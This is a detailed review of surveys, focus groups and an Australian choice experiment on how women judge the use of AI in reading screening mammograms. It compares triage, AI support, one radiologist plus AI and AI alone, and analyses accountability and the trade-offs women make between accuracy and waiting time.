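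Even so, this form of triage removed a lot of human reading. In the questionnaire's description, no human would read the lowest-risk mammograms, and the rest would be reviewed by "a human specialist", not two. A programme could keep double reading for the other women, or have one person read the lowest-risk mammograms, as in Sweden's MASAI trial. The Grampian women rated neither version, and both might have been more popular.

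Holen and colleagues asked women in Norway whether they would take part in studies of AI. For a study of AI support, 64.0% were willing and 9.5% refused outright. For a study of triage, 54.9% were willing and 13.9% refused outright, leaving about 31% who neither agreed nor refused outright.

These answers are only indirect evidence of how women rate the arrangements, because a woman might join a study to help research or refuse because she dislikes being in studies. It is also unclear whether the women expected the lowest-risk group to have one human reader or none. *Artificial intelligence AI in mammographic screening in Norway* (Open Access Government, 2024), an account of the programme's plans, describes triage as using AI alone to sort examinations into groups, which could fit either arrangement.

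In their Milan study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes to the use of AI*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2023) found that 94% of the women wanted radiologists always to provide their own report, while 90% agreed that AI could help choose which cases need further investigation. These results seem at first to contradict each other, because if AI chooses the cases, a radiologist would not seem to need to report on all of them.

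The two answers are compatible if AI decides the order in which radiologists read the mammograms. In the paper's tables, the first question is whether a radiologist should always view the mammogram regardless of AI use, and the second is whether AI should choose which examinations to report first. AI could put the most suspicious mammograms first, and a radiologist could still read all of them. Women with suspicious mammograms might then get their results sooner.

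Most women (77%) also agreed with AI as a second reader, which is compatible with the other two statements. AI could sort the mammograms, a radiologist could read each one, and the AI could then check the radiologist's reading. Since 94%, 90% and 77% of the women agreed with the three statements, at least 61% must have agreed with all three. A programme could therefore satisfy most of the women on all three points, but only if a radiologist read every mammogram. The 90% agreement with triage is not evidence that women support triage that leaves the lowest-risk group without a human reader.

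The 77% is hard to interpret because Pesapane and colleagues word the statement in two ways. In one place, they describe the women as agreeing that AI should "at least" be a second reader. In a table, the question is whether AI should do "only" the second reading, to verify the radiologist's first one. Someone who wanted AI to do more would agree with the first version and disagree with the second. The women answered in Italian, and we can't tell from the English versions which meaning they had in mind. The 23% who disagreed could include both women who wanted no AI and women who wanted more of it.

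Pesapane and colleagues wrote their questions to make women take a positive or negative position, which probably raised the percentages too. The Dutch survey allowed neutral answers. Excluding those answers, Dutch support for AI as a second reader would be about 60%, much closer to the 77% in Milan. Some of the apparent enthusiasm in Milan may therefore have come from women who would have chosen a neutral answer if they had been offered one.

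### Does it matter who reads first?

Women may care whether the radiologist or the AI reads first, but the survey results are mixed. The Dutch researchers found the most support for a radiologist as first reader and AI as second. Women in Stockholm had the most confidence in the opposite order, a computer reading followed by a physician's. Women in Dallas more often wanted a radiologist to review an abnormal finding by AI than AI to review one by a radiologist, but they were rating the need for a second opinion, not choosing the reading order for every mammogram.

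Women may care less about whether the radiologist or the AI reads first than about whether a person makes the final decision. That would fit the Stockholm result and the high approval in Grampian for one radiologist plus AI, where the questionnaire did not specify who would read first but stated that a specialist would settle disagreements. The Dutch result is less clear, because women may have assumed that the radiologist would stay in charge after the AI's check. This explanation is an inference from differently worded questions, and none of the surveys tested it directly.

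None of these surveys separates the order of reading from the loss of a human reader. Survey questions that put AI first often also have it decide whose mammograms a person reads, as in the Grampian triage scenario, while those that put it second usually make it sound like an extra check. Women who prefer a radiologist to read first might be objecting to AI going first or to the chance that no person will look at all. The Norwegian preference question, as Carter and colleagues summarise it, paired a radiologist with AI without giving an order.

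A clearer test would keep the number of radiologists the same and change only the order. The same women could rate one radiologist reading before AI, then rate the same pair with the order reversed, with the same rule for disagreements. They would also need to know whether the radiologist sees the AI's result before deciding.

### What readers wanted

The people who read mammograms gave similar answers in two surveys from 2020 and 2021, before much evidence on AI from real screening was available.

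*AI in breast screening mammography* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2022) reports a May 2020 survey of 87 UK breast screening readers, about a tenth of the country's total. They answered before the women in Grampian and were given almost the same four scenarios, so their views can be compared with those of women from one part of the UK. The readers preferred AI to replace one of the first two readers and objected to it replacing all human readers. Their views were mixed on triage with no human reader for the lowest-risk group.

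Readers differed most from the women over AI support, which was one of the women's two favourites but divided the readers. A likely reason is that support leaves readers with all their existing work and gives them something else to look at, while to women the extra checking sounds safer and adds no work. One UK respondent commented that double reading with AI would not save much radiology time.

*Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) reports a survey sent in late autumn 2021 to the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging. Of the 47 who replied, 21 (44.7%) preferred AI to replace one of two readers and 14 (29.8%) preferred to add it to both. Six chose triage, which could mean one human reader or none for the lowest-risk group. Two chose AI alone, and four wanted no AI. One radiologist, who had found AI marks on harmless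 features annoying, wrote that checking them "made the work slower and disrupted the work pace".

The sample is so small that each respondent accounts for about two percentage points, and replacing one reader with AI beat adding AI to both readers by only seven people. The opposition to AI alone is much clearer. Only about a quarter of the Swedish respondents thought that AI would weaken their role, so protecting their jobs may not be the main reason for this opposition. Those who had more trouble finding time to read mammograms tended to be more positive about AI, which suggests that many saw it as a way to reduce their workload.

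The UK readers also considered whether a specialist should see the AI's result, a question missing from the women's questionnaires. About half thought that the first and second readers should see it, and 68% thought that the third reader or arbitration panel should. One respondent worried that readers would "have too much faith in [the AI's] abilities". For women who want an independent human check, whether the readers see the AI's result could matter as much as how many readers there are.

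Readers' support for AI also depended on evidence. In the UK, 77% of readers considered national guidelines essential before introducing AI, and 60% wanted independent prospective studies, which follow patients as screening takes place. De Vries and colleagues point out that readers were generally positive even though most of the evidence then available involved the companies selling the AI.

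## Why do women want people to read their mammograms?

Most surveys record which arrangement women prefer, but not why. The fullest account of their reasons comes from Australia, where 40 women learned how programmes read mammograms and then discussed four ways of using AI. Carter and colleagues published the first analysis of these discussions and Popic and colleagues published the second, so both papers describe the same women.

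### What the Australian women learned first

A market research company recruited the women in 2022 through Facebook and random telephone calls. Four of the eight groups were for women who had attended screening in the past four years, and the other four were for women who had not. The researchers excluded women if they or a close relative or friend had had breast cancer.

Over six days, each woman watched three videos of five to ten minutes. The videos covered AI in general, breast screening and the possible arrangements, and the evidence on how well AI performed in each arrangement. The women could post questions for the researchers to answer. They then met online in groups of four to six for 90 minutes, and a moderator asked what they thought of each arrangement and why.

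This preparation gave the women something more definite to judge than an imagined AI, but it also gave the researchers a good deal of influence. For example, they told the women that programmes were interested in AI because of a shortage of radiologists, which made jobs and training obvious topics.

The researchers chose not to count how many women held each view, because they were using a method for finding patterns of reasoning. The groups can therefore show why a woman might choose an arrangement, but not what share of women would. The participants were also somewhat younger than Australian women of screening age in general, and more likely to have a degree.

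### Yes to AI, on four conditions

Most of the women were open to AI if programmes met certain conditions, which the researchers grouped into four categories, including human control. Whether or not they liked AI, the women wanted radiologists to keep reading mammograms and to oversee the AI. They credited radiologists with experience, intuition and flexibility, and they wanted someone who could explain a decision and answer for it.

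They also wanted evidence. Radiologists had found cancers in their friends and relatives, while one woman called AI "untried". Some wanted to see trials but did not want to be the test subjects. When the moderator asked how accurate AI would have to be, answers ranged from as accurate as a radiologist to 100% accurate. The videos presented the evidence as it stood in 2022, so these women might judge some arrangements differently now.

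Women also wanted time to get used to AI. They suggested that programmes introduce it slowly, tell participants about it and perhaps let them opt out. One woman assumed that anyone who objected could still have a specialist read her mammogram. When the moderator replied that women get whatever the public programme offers, the woman still thought there should be a choice.

The women also wanted a good reason for introducing AI. Some accepted that there was a shortage of radiologists, while others suspected cost-cutting or asked why the health service could not train more people. One woman compared AI to supermarket self-checkouts, which she blamed for taking jobs from young people.

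Because of this last condition, some women might reject an AI that was more accurate than any radiologist if enough radiologists were available to do the work. Popic and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy is unlikely to persuade every woman to let AI make final decisions when clinicians could make them. By the same logic, a woman might refuse AI in a well-staffed programme but accept it in one that would otherwise have to cut back.

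### How the women judged each arrangement

Women who favoured AI support liked that two radiologists would still read every mammogram, with AI as their tool. AI support was also the smallest change. When the moderator pressed them on the risk of more false alarms, some replied that the two or three radiologists involved would rule them out.

Opponents of AI support also gave human control as a reason for their view. They valued people reaching their own conclusions, and feared that radiologists would not do so if they could see the AI's results. Keeping the same number of human readers therefore did not satisfy everyone who wanted human control. Opponents also took the false alarms more seriously, and worried that AI support would do nothing about the shortage of radiologists.

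One radiologist plus AI appealed to women as a compromise because a radiologist would still look at every mammogram, the process would resemble the current one, and the programme would need fewer radiologists. Evidence that arbitration could reduce false alarms reassured some supporters. Most objections came from women who preferred AI support. They did not think AI was good enough to make any decision on its own, and said it would have to be 100% accurate.

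In the radiologist-plus-AI model, the AI cannot settle a case by itself. But when it agrees with the radiologist that a mammogram is clear, no second person looks for anything the radiologist missed. That is a loss, though a smaller one than letting AI decide.

The women consistently rejected having AI read mammograms without a radiologist. It seemed futuristic to them, and the evidence did not convince them that it performed well enough. Some could imagine accepting it in 10 or 20 years. Others said they never would, because radiologists would lose jobs and skills, and no person would be accountable. Better results might persuade the first group, but would not resolve the second group's concerns.

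Some women accepted arrangements they did not necessarily like. They thought AI was coming anyway, so they chose what they expected health services to consider realistic. One said that replacing a radiologist was "fine", which a survey would probably count as support, but she then added that AI would come in "whether we like it or not".

### Must a person see every image?

The women's opinions varied most on triage. In the version they discussed, AI cleared the lowest-risk mammograms and no radiologist read them. Whether a woman could accept this depended partly on what she meant by human control.

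Some women thought that any mammogram carried a risk of a wrong result, so a person had to look at each one. Others thought that only some mammograms were difficult, and that human control could mean sending those to the experts. They liked that a programme could adjust the AI's threshold according to its performance, so that AI cleared only very low-risk mammograms.

Women who believed that a person should read every mammogram did not change their minds when they heard evidence that triage was safe. Those who were already open to several arrangements gave the evidence more weight and often chose triage. Women who particularly wanted to avoid false alarms also tended to prefer triage or one radiologist plus AI, because of the figures in the videos.

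Some women suggested that people could check a sample of the mammograms that AI had cleared. This would help a programme monitor the AI, but it would protect only the women whose images were in the sample. The sample would also have to be large, because at Australia's rate of interval cancers, a random sample of 500 cleared mammograms would include fewer than one such cancer on average.

The Australian women did not consider the design of Sweden's MASAI trial. It might come closer to satisfying both sides, because a person sees every image and the most suspicious ones get more attention.

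### Four attitudes among women in Victoria

Personal experience can also shape what a woman wants from a mammogram reader. For *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, researchers spoke to 26 BreastScreen Victoria clients between February and September 2022, in focus groups, in pairs or alone. They sorted the women into four types and took the types' names from research on how older people use technology.

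The researchers classed 13 women as Enthusiasts, who were excited about AI and expected it to improve screening. Eight were Practicalists, who saw AI as a useful tool but had no experience of it in healthcare. Two were Traditionalists, who preferred human doctors in all circumstances, and three were Guardians, who worried about privacy and the wider risks of the technology.

Kim, an Enthusiast (all names are pseudonyms), called herself computer illiterate but strongly supported AI. She thought two readers were better than one and did not mind whether the second was a human or a computer. Judith, another Enthusiast, had learned she had breast cancer within a year of a clear screening result. She wished AI had also read her earlier mammogram, in case it could have found something.

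The Australian dialogue groups excluded women who had had breast cancer, so they included no one like Judith. Excluding them may have made support for AI look weaker than it is, because a woman who wonders whether radiologists missed her cancer has a particular reason to want an extra check. But even Judith wanted AI in addition to a radiologist.

Some opposition came from distrust of companies or the government and had little to do with how well anyone reads a mammogram. Barbara, a Guardian, asked whether a company was pushing for AI and would benefit from it. She softened when the interviewer said AI was meant to relieve the shortage of radiologists and improve accuracy, and that no profit-driven businesses were involved. But she became more opposed when the conversation turned to data security. She did not trust the government with her information, and keeping a second radiologist would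 not have changed her mind.

Half the participants were Enthusiasts, but this is not a good estimate of the proportion among women in Victoria, because all 26 participants had volunteered for the discussions and 16 were 70 or older. One of the facilitators was also a surgeon in the screening programme, which may have made some women less willing to criticise it.

### What would go with the second radiologist?

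Women have several reasons for wanting two people to read a mammogram, and one radiologist plus AI would preserve some of what they value. One reason is that a second reader may catch a cancer the first missed. Gatting, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptability of artificial intelligence in breast screening*, found that missed cancers were a dominant worry among 64 women in England, aged 45 to 70, who took part in 12 focus groups in November 2022. The researchers tried to include women from ethnic minorities and lower occupational grades, and some who disliked AI.

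These women wanted as much checking as possible, so they liked the idea of AI as another reader. One radiologist plus AI still gives a second chance to find a cancer if the AI detects cancers that the radiologist misses. Only trials can show whether the AI finds as many of these missed cancers as a second radiologist would.

More checking can also cause more false alarms, but the English women did not express concern about them. They tended to think of screening as a test that gives a definite answer. Swedish women heard more about the trade-off. For *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women in February 2023 at a hospital that was testing AI alongside two radiologists. The interviewer explained that a more sensitive AI would lead to more recalls of women without cancer. The women still preferred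 extra recalls to a missed cancer.

A second radiologist also offers an independent judgement. One radiologist plus AI can keep this independence if the radiologist decides before seeing the AI's result. Otherwise, this arrangement raises the same worry some Australian women had about AI support. Double reading does not guarantee independence either, because in some programmes the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict.

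Two of the Swedish women also pointed out that AI's errors can be systematic. A radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day affects a limited number of women, but a fault in the AI could affect women across a whole programme. Double reading now gives different women different second readers, whereas every woman would have the same one if AI replaced them all. The remaining radiologist could still catch some of the AI's errors, but would have no human colleague to help unless the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

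The Swedish women were also less forgiving of AI than of radiologists. They found a radiologist's mistakes understandable because people make mistakes, but most expected AI to make none. Some English women also wanted AI to be 100% accurate, while others would tolerate errors while the technology was new. Women who judge AI more harshly might think a radiologist with AI is worse than two radiologists, even if both pairs missed the same number of cancers.

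Women also want people to read their mammograms because a person can explain the result. One Australian woman said that a specialist could do so "in human terms". In the Dallas survey by Ozcan and colleagues, 76.6% of women were concerned about less interaction with the radiologist. But in organised screening, a woman may never meet the people who read her mammogram. At the Swedish hospital, women with clear results get them by post after about two weeks. Replacing one reader with AI would not change that, and recalled women would still meet staff at their next appointment.

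Some of the desire for a human touch seems to come from a misunderstanding about which part of screening AI would do. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* (2023), an earlier study by the team that ran the dialogue groups, some women thought that AI would replace the staff who take the images. In Jovanović and colleagues' Serbian discussions, one woman preferred a physician because the patient can guide him during the examination. Her reason makes sense for an appointment, but not for a radiologist who reads the images after the patient has gone home.

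Women also thought about the future of the profession. One Australian pointed out that specialists teach students, so cutting their numbers could create shortages elsewhere. Some Swedish women worried that if AI made the first assessment alone, radiologists would see only the images it selected. Pairing one radiologist with AI avoids this, because the radiologist still reads every mammogram, including the normal ones.

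But it halves the number of human readings. A programme could share the remaining readings among the same number of radiologists, who would each get less practice, or employ fewer radiologists, who would keep their skills but have fewer colleagues. One Swedish woman was more optimistic and thought that radiologists would have to keep improving their skills to develop the AI.

Women also tend to trust human readers because they are familiar, and some Australian women chose one radiologist plus AI because it resembled the current process. Women in England described technology as moving too fast and felt that the health service made decisions without consulting them. Keeping one or even two radiologists would not give these women more of a say. The Swedish women trusted their health service so much that some did not feel they needed detailed information about its use of AI.

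### Who should answer for a mistake?

Some women want a human reader so that a person is accountable. Three surveys asked who should take responsibility for a mistake, but they described different mistakes.

| Survey | Mistake | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2021 | An AI error | The radiologist and the software developer (52%) |
| Dallas, 2023 | A cancer that AI missed | Everyone (57.7%) |
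| Dublin, 2024 | A wrong result after both a radiologist and AI read the mammogram | The radiologist and the software developer (73.7%) |

The high figure in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, the Dublin study, may reflect the wording of the question rather than a greater willingness among patients there to share the blame. The Dublin question described a mistake involving both a radiologist and AI, so it was natural to blame both. The Dallas question was about a mistake by AI, and "everyone" could include the hospital. Only 14.9% of the Dallas women would hold the manufacturer responsible.

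Experience of screening may affect whom women blame. Pesapane and colleagues found that 26% of Milan women at their first screening blamed the radiologist, compared with 19% of those who had been screened before. Only 1% of the first-timers blamed the developer, compared with 15% of the others.

In interviews, some women placed more of the responsibility on the doctor. A Swedish woman said the radiologist was always accountable because people could not blame the technology. An Australian woman asked whom people could blame if something went wrong, since they could not blame a robot. But the English women did not bring up accountability, and the Swedish interviewer had asked about it directly. Accountability may matter to many women once someone raises it, without being their main reason for wanting a human reader.

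When one radiologist reads each mammogram with AI, there is still a radiologist who has seen the images and can answer for the reading. This does not settle how to share the blame if, for example, the AI correctly flags a cancer and the arbitrating radiologist dismisses it. It is harder to see how responsibility would be shared under triage in which AI alone reads the lowest-risk mammograms, because if AI cleared a woman who had cancer, no radiologist would have judged her images. None of the three survey questions specified that situation.

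### Did women want double reading before they heard of it?

Many women who seem to prefer double reading may not have known that it existed. In the Australian choice experiment by Pearce and colleagues, only 21% of respondents knew about double reading with arbitration, although two-thirds had attended screening. More knew about the parts of screening that affected them directly, such as the ages at which the programme invites women (84%) and the wait of about two weeks for results (45%).

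The Serbian women were also unsure. The belief that several radiologists read every mammogram was as common among them as the belief that more than one reads it only if it looks suspicious.

Most women therefore cannot have preferred double reading until someone described it to them. One woman in the Australian dialogue groups felt reassured when she first learned about arbitration. Her preference is new but still genuine, and she has better grounds for it than someone who has never thought about how programmes read mammograms.

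But a preference that forms this way may depend on how researchers describe the options. If they explain that two radiologists read every mammogram and then suggest replacing one, they present the change as a loss. Researchers did this in both the dialogue groups and the choice experiment, where the questions about women's knowledge also told them about current practice. To measure the effect, researchers could describe the same arrangements to everyone but tell only half the women which one their programme uses.

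Women's answers so far suggest that they care much more about keeping one radiologist than about keeping a second. In the Norwegian survey, nearly twice as many women chose a radiologist and AI as chose two radiologists. In the Australian choice experiment, women preferred two radiologists with AI support to one radiologist plus AI, but they objected much more strongly to AI alone.

All 16 Swedish women would accept AI as long as one radiologist took part in the first round of reading, although their hospital used two. They were a small group with high trust in healthcare, and 47 of the 63 women invited did not take part. Women with less trust might have insisted on keeping both radiologists.

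## Would a more accurate or faster AI change women's minds?

Better accuracy would change some women's minds, but mostly about arrangements in which a radiologist still reads the mammograms. Faster results would probably change fewer minds. The best evidence is the Australian discrete choice experiment, because women had to give up one thing to get another. In an ordinary survey, a woman can ask for an accurate AI, quick results and two radiologists all at once.

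### How the Australian experiment worked

The 802 participants came from an online panel and were aged 40 to 74. Pearce and colleagues ran the survey under a 2023 ethics approval and published the results in April 2025, so participants answered sometime between those dates.

In each question, women chose between two imaginary screening programmes that both used AI. The programmes differed in six features: the AI's role, its accuracy, its owner, how well its data represented women, what the programme did with each woman's own data, and the wait for results. For example, one programme might offer triage by a very accurate, foreign-owned AI, with results in two days. The other might keep two radiologists, supported by a less accurate, publicly owned AI, with results in two weeks.

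The features could combine into 1,296 programmes. Pearce and colleagues used a statistical design to pick 32 pairs, and gave each woman eight of them plus two check questions. One check repeated an earlier pair, and 74% of women chose the same programme again. The other included one programme that was plainly better, and 91% chose it. Only 3% failed both checks, so most women were paying attention, though many were unsure about the closer choices.

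A logit model turns these choices into weights. It assumes that each feature's weight raises or lowers a programme's total appeal, and that women usually, but not always, choose the programme with the higher total. If programme A has total *A* and programme B has total *B*, the share of women choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*A* − *B*)). Equal totals give 50%, and a one-unit lead for programme A gives 73%. The researchers' software looks for the weights that best fit the women's actual choices.

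| Feature | Starting point | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Two radiologists with AI support | One radiologist plus AI | −0.300 |
| | | Triage, with no human reader for the lowest-risk half | −0.628 |
| | | AI alone | −1.153 |
| Accuracy | Better than 75% of radiologists | Each extra percentage point, up to 100% | +0.022 |
| Owner | Australian health department, not for profit | Australian company, for profit | −0.286 |
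| | | International company, for profit | −0.840 |
| Women represented in the AI's data | All | Most (75%) | −0.102 |
| | | About half | −0.231 |
| Use of the woman's own data | Her own care only | Better services or research | 0.000 |
| | | Improving the AI | +0.034 |
| Wait for results | 2 days | Each extra day, up to 14 | −0.030 |

The baseline for the AI's role is two radiologists who can both see the AI's result, which is not how Australian screening works today, so it is wrong to call this highest-ranked arrangement "current practice". All the programmes used AI, so the weights can't show whether women would rather keep ordinary double reading.

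Privacy had no detectable effect on the choices, although 35.5% of the women in the Dallas survey by Ozcan and colleagues were very or extremely concerned about it. People can worry about something and still not give up much to avoid it. (The Australian survey offered only the use of anonymous data, which may have made the issue seem minor.)

### How much faster would the results have to be?

Dividing the weight for a reading arrangement by the weight for a day's wait gives the number of days by which the wait would have to shorten to make up for that arrangement. For one radiologist plus AI, that is 0.300 / 0.030, or 10 days. Dividing by the accuracy weight instead gives the gain in accuracy that would make up for it.

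| Instead of two radiologists with AI support | Share who would still choose the two radiologists, all else equal | Faster results needed to compensate | Extra accuracy needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist plus AI | 57% | 10 days | 14 points |
| Triage, with no human reader for the lowest-risk half | 65% | 21 days | 29 points |
| AI alone | 76% | 38 days | 52 points |

(Pearce and colleagues report 39 days for AI alone, presumably because they used unrounded weights.)

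Australian women wait about two weeks for their results, so only the first of these savings is possible. Making up for triage would take a saving of 21 days, about a week longer than the entire wait. Waits in the survey ranged from two to 14 days, so figures like 21 and 38 days are best read as meaning that no realistic saving would be enough.

Even the 10-day figure is approximate. Combining the extremes of the two confidence intervals gives a deliberately wide range of about 6 to 17 days. The method also assumes that women judge a delay in a questionnaire as they would a real one, but some might find the real wait much harder.

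It isn't clear that one radiologist plus AI could deliver results 10 days sooner. A radiologist usually reads a mammogram in less than a minute, so most of the two weeks must be queues and administration. A woman whose mammogram still needs a radiologist would still have to queue, though perhaps for less time. AI could speed up results most where no person has to read the mammogram, which is the arrangement women like least.

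Ozcan and colleagues found that 57.1% of the Dallas women were willing to wait between several hours and a few days for a radiologist's review, while 19.5% wanted immediate results from AI. A few days is much shorter than the Australian wait, so the Dallas women had less to gain from speed, and their answers don't show how many would accept a two-week wait.

The 19.5% who wanted an immediate AI result were 101 women, but only 23 women were comfortable with AI as the only reader. At least 78 of the 101 were therefore not comfortable with AI alone. Perhaps they wanted a quick provisional answer and a radiologist's reading later. A clinic could offer that, but some women would then get a clear result from the AI and learn days later that the radiologist had found a possible problem.

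### How much more accurate would the AI have to be?

Pearce and colleagues described the AI's accuracy by comparing it with radiologists, from more accurate than 75% of them at the lowest level to more accurate than all of them at the highest. At 0.022 per percentage point, that 25-point difference is worth 0.55.

That 0.55 is more than the 0.300 that women took off for replacing one radiologist. If the model is right, women would prefer replacing one of a programme's two radiologists to keeping both, provided the change brought in a much better AI. The 0.55 is slightly less than the 0.628 they took off for triage and much less than the 1.153 for AI alone.

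When women choose between the most accurate AI doing triage and two radiologists supported by the least accurate AI, the model predicts that 48% would choose triage and 52% the two radiologists, a difference well within the margin of error. If the most accurate AI instead read the mammograms alone, the model predicts that 35% would choose it and 65% would choose the two radiologists with the least accurate AI.

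Cutting the wait for results from 14 days to two adds 0.36 to the gain from better accuracy, for a total of 0.91. That is enough to put triage ahead, with 57% of women choosing it, but not AI alone, which 44% would choose even with the best accuracy and fastest results in the survey.

Ownership of the AI matters more to women than its accuracy or speed. Moving ownership from a foreign company to the health department is worth 0.840, or about 28 days of waiting. A programme that wanted women to accept triage might get further by changing who owns the AI than by improving it.

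The accuracy figures rank the AI against radiologists but don't show how many cancers it finds. If most radiologists perform about equally well, an AI could outrank many of them by finding only a few more cancers. Some women may also have taken "more accurate than 95% of radiologists" to mean "right 95% of the time", which is a different and less impressive claim.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how an AI balances missed cancers against false alarms. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed patients in 43 countries in 2023 and asked which kind of error they would prefer an AI to make. Almost half (46.5%) preferred an AI that missed almost nothing but often gave false alarms, while 36.3% preferred one that rarely gave false alarms but sometimes missed a diagnosis. Two women who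 both want a more accurate AI may want different thresholds for flagging a mammogram.

The Australian model also gives accuracy the same value in every arrangement, which is unlikely to be right. An AI's accuracy should matter much more to a woman if nobody else will read her mammogram than if two radiologists will. If so, the model underestimates how much a more accurate AI would add to the appeal of AI alone, and overestimates how much it would add to the appeal of AI support.

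The women's inconsistent answers also affect some of the results. Erratic answers shrink all the weights towards zero, which pulls the predicted shares towards 50%, so the 76% predicted to choose two radiologists over AI alone may be an underestimate. The figures in days and points are ratios of two weights, so any shrinkage common to both cancels out.

### Three groups behind the average

The average weights may not match those of any individual Australian woman. Pearce and colleagues also fitted a latent class model, which groups people who choose in similar ways and estimates separate weights for each group. A model with three groups fitted the data best.

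| | "Accuracy above all" (40%) | "AI averse" (42%) | "AI concerned" (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist plus AI | −0.350 | −0.417 | −5.251 |
| Triage, with no human reader for the lowest-risk half | −0.169 | −1.387 | −12.997 |
| AI alone | −0.097 | −2.957 | −9.003 |
| Accuracy, per point | +0.034 | +0.019 | −0.191 |
| International company as owner | −0.219 | −0.766 | −19.417 |
| Each extra day's wait | −0.043 | −0.028 | −0.176 |

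The first group had little objection to AI working alone. Its weight of −0.097 for that option is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and three points of extra accuracy would make up for it. Given a choice between the most accurate AI working alone and the least accurate one supporting two radiologists, about 68% of this group would choose the AI alone.

Oddly, the same group disliked one radiologist plus AI more than AI alone. Perhaps some of these women thought that a radiologist who was less accurate than the AI would only hinder it. The estimates overlap, though, so the order of the three arrangements within this group does not support strong conclusions.

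The second group is about the same size and has almost the opposite preferences. All else equal, 95% of these women would choose two radiologists with AI support over AI alone. That figure would drop only to 92% if AI alone had the best accuracy and the radiologists with AI support had the worst. To make up for the loss of both radiologists, accuracy would have to rise by more than 150 points on a scale that stops at 100. The 25-point difference in the survey would just about make up for the loss of one.

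The 76% average therefore combines a group that was nearly indifferent with a group that was nearly unanimous. A programme would misread both groups if it treated the average as a mild general preference that a little more accuracy might overcome.

The third group objected most to foreign ownership and then to triage. Its weights are very large because these women seem to have chosen almost entirely by a few features. When nobody in a group ever accepts a feature, no finite weight is large enough to fit the data, so the estimate keeps growing. The interval for foreign ownership runs from about −32 to −7. Taken literally, the weight for accuracy means that these women wanted a *less* accurate AI, which is hard to believe. With only about 144 women in the group, the safest conclusion is that some people care a great deal about who owns the AI, and that the experiment can't show how they would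 weigh ownership against accuracy.

Group membership is also uncertain. The model estimates each woman's probability of belonging to each group, and the highest of these probabilities averaged 86% across women.

### What patients in Dublin said about accuracy and efficiency

The Dublin survey asked the question more directly. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports that, of 1,534 patients, 66.1% would prefer a radiologist to review their mammogram even if AI were more accurate, and 75.4% would prefer one even if AI were more efficient. Between 8 July and 4 October 2024, staff at a hospital breast clinic gave patients a paper questionnaire to fill in while they waited for a scan. Patients returned 1,767 questionnaires, and the researchers excluded 233 of them, mainly because of unanswered questions.

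These patients were more willing to give up the radiologist for accuracy than for efficiency. At least 142 of them preferred a radiologist to a more efficient AI but not to a more accurate one. But "efficient" is vague, and some patients may have thought of quicker results while others thought of a hospital trying to save money.

In an earlier question, which did not assume greater accuracy, 1,026 patients disagreed with AI as the only reader. When asked to suppose that AI was more accurate, 1,014 still preferred a radiologist. The questions differed, so the difference of 12 does not show how many patients changed their minds. But if these patients had mainly been waiting for greater accuracy, the second number should have been much lower.

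The other 33.9% did not all prefer the AI, because patients could also answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed. Some patients who preferred a radiologist also accepted AI. Since 61% agreed to a radiologist and AI reading together, at least 27% of patients must have wanted both that arrangement and a radiologist's review regardless of the AI's accuracy.

The clinic's patients differ from women at screening. Half had come because of a breast symptom, and almost a quarter had already had breast cancer. In this kind of clinic, one consultant usually reads each mammogram, so AI alone would replace the only reader, whereas Irish screening uses two. A patient with a lump may also have more reason to want a doctor's opinion.

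Only 37% of the patients were between 50 and 69, the ages at which Ireland invites women for screening. If AI were more accurate, the ratio of patients preferring a radiologist to neutral patients was 1.6 times as high in this group as among those under 40, after adjusting for education, interest in AI and experience of breast cancer. Surveying only women of screening age might therefore have raised the 66.1%, while surveying women at a screening centre instead of a symptom clinic might have lowered it.

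More educated patients were less often neutral and seem to have been more likely to hold an opinion, whether for or against AI. When asked if they would still prefer the radiologist if AI were more accurate, their ratio of disagreeing to being neutral was more than three times that of patients whose education had ended at secondary school. They were also more likely to oppose AI as the only reader in the earlier question.

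The survey's size doesn't make up for its weaknesses. The researchers wrote the questionnaire themselves and did not test it on patients first. It was only in English, and all the questions had tick-box answers, so women could not explain why they wanted a radiologist. The clinic did not count how many patients attended, so the response rate is unknown.

### Do women doubt the AI, or want a person anyway?

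A woman who prefers a radiologist to a more accurate AI may not believe that the AI is more accurate, even if she read in the questionnaire that it is. In that case, good trial results might persuade her. Or she may believe it and want a person for other reasons that trial results would not address, such as having someone who can answer for a mistake.

Doubt about AI's accuracy is common. In Dallas, 26.2% of the women thought AI was worse than a radiologist at detecting breast cancer, and only 14.7% thought it was better. Women asked in a survey to imagine a more accurate AI may still not believe it is more accurate.

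People can become somewhat more willing to choose AI if their doctor says it is more accurate. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 2,675 US adults in early 2021. Participants imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and chose between a specialist and an AI clinic. A random half read that, according to their doctor, studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists. This multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 1.48, which would, for example, raise the share choosing it from 43% to about 53%. The effect was real but modest, which suggests that people care about more than accuracy.

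Before the experiment, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 24 patients in Arizona. Most said they would see only the oncologist, even though the interviewer had told them the AI was more accurate. Some of them did not quite accept that claim because, in their experience, technology fails.

Some women also set a higher bar for AI than for people, as in the Swedish interviews by Viberg Johansson and colleagues. Staff in a Danish radiology department would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI, according to *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023). If a radiologist had an error rate of 11.3%, an AI that made a third fewer errors would still not meet the staff's standard. Women who attend screening might set different limits, but they too could consider an AI more accurate than a radiologist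 and still not accurate enough.

Some women in the Australian dialogue groups told Popic and colleagues that AI would have to be 100% accurate. No AI could meet that standard, because no reader can find every interval cancer.

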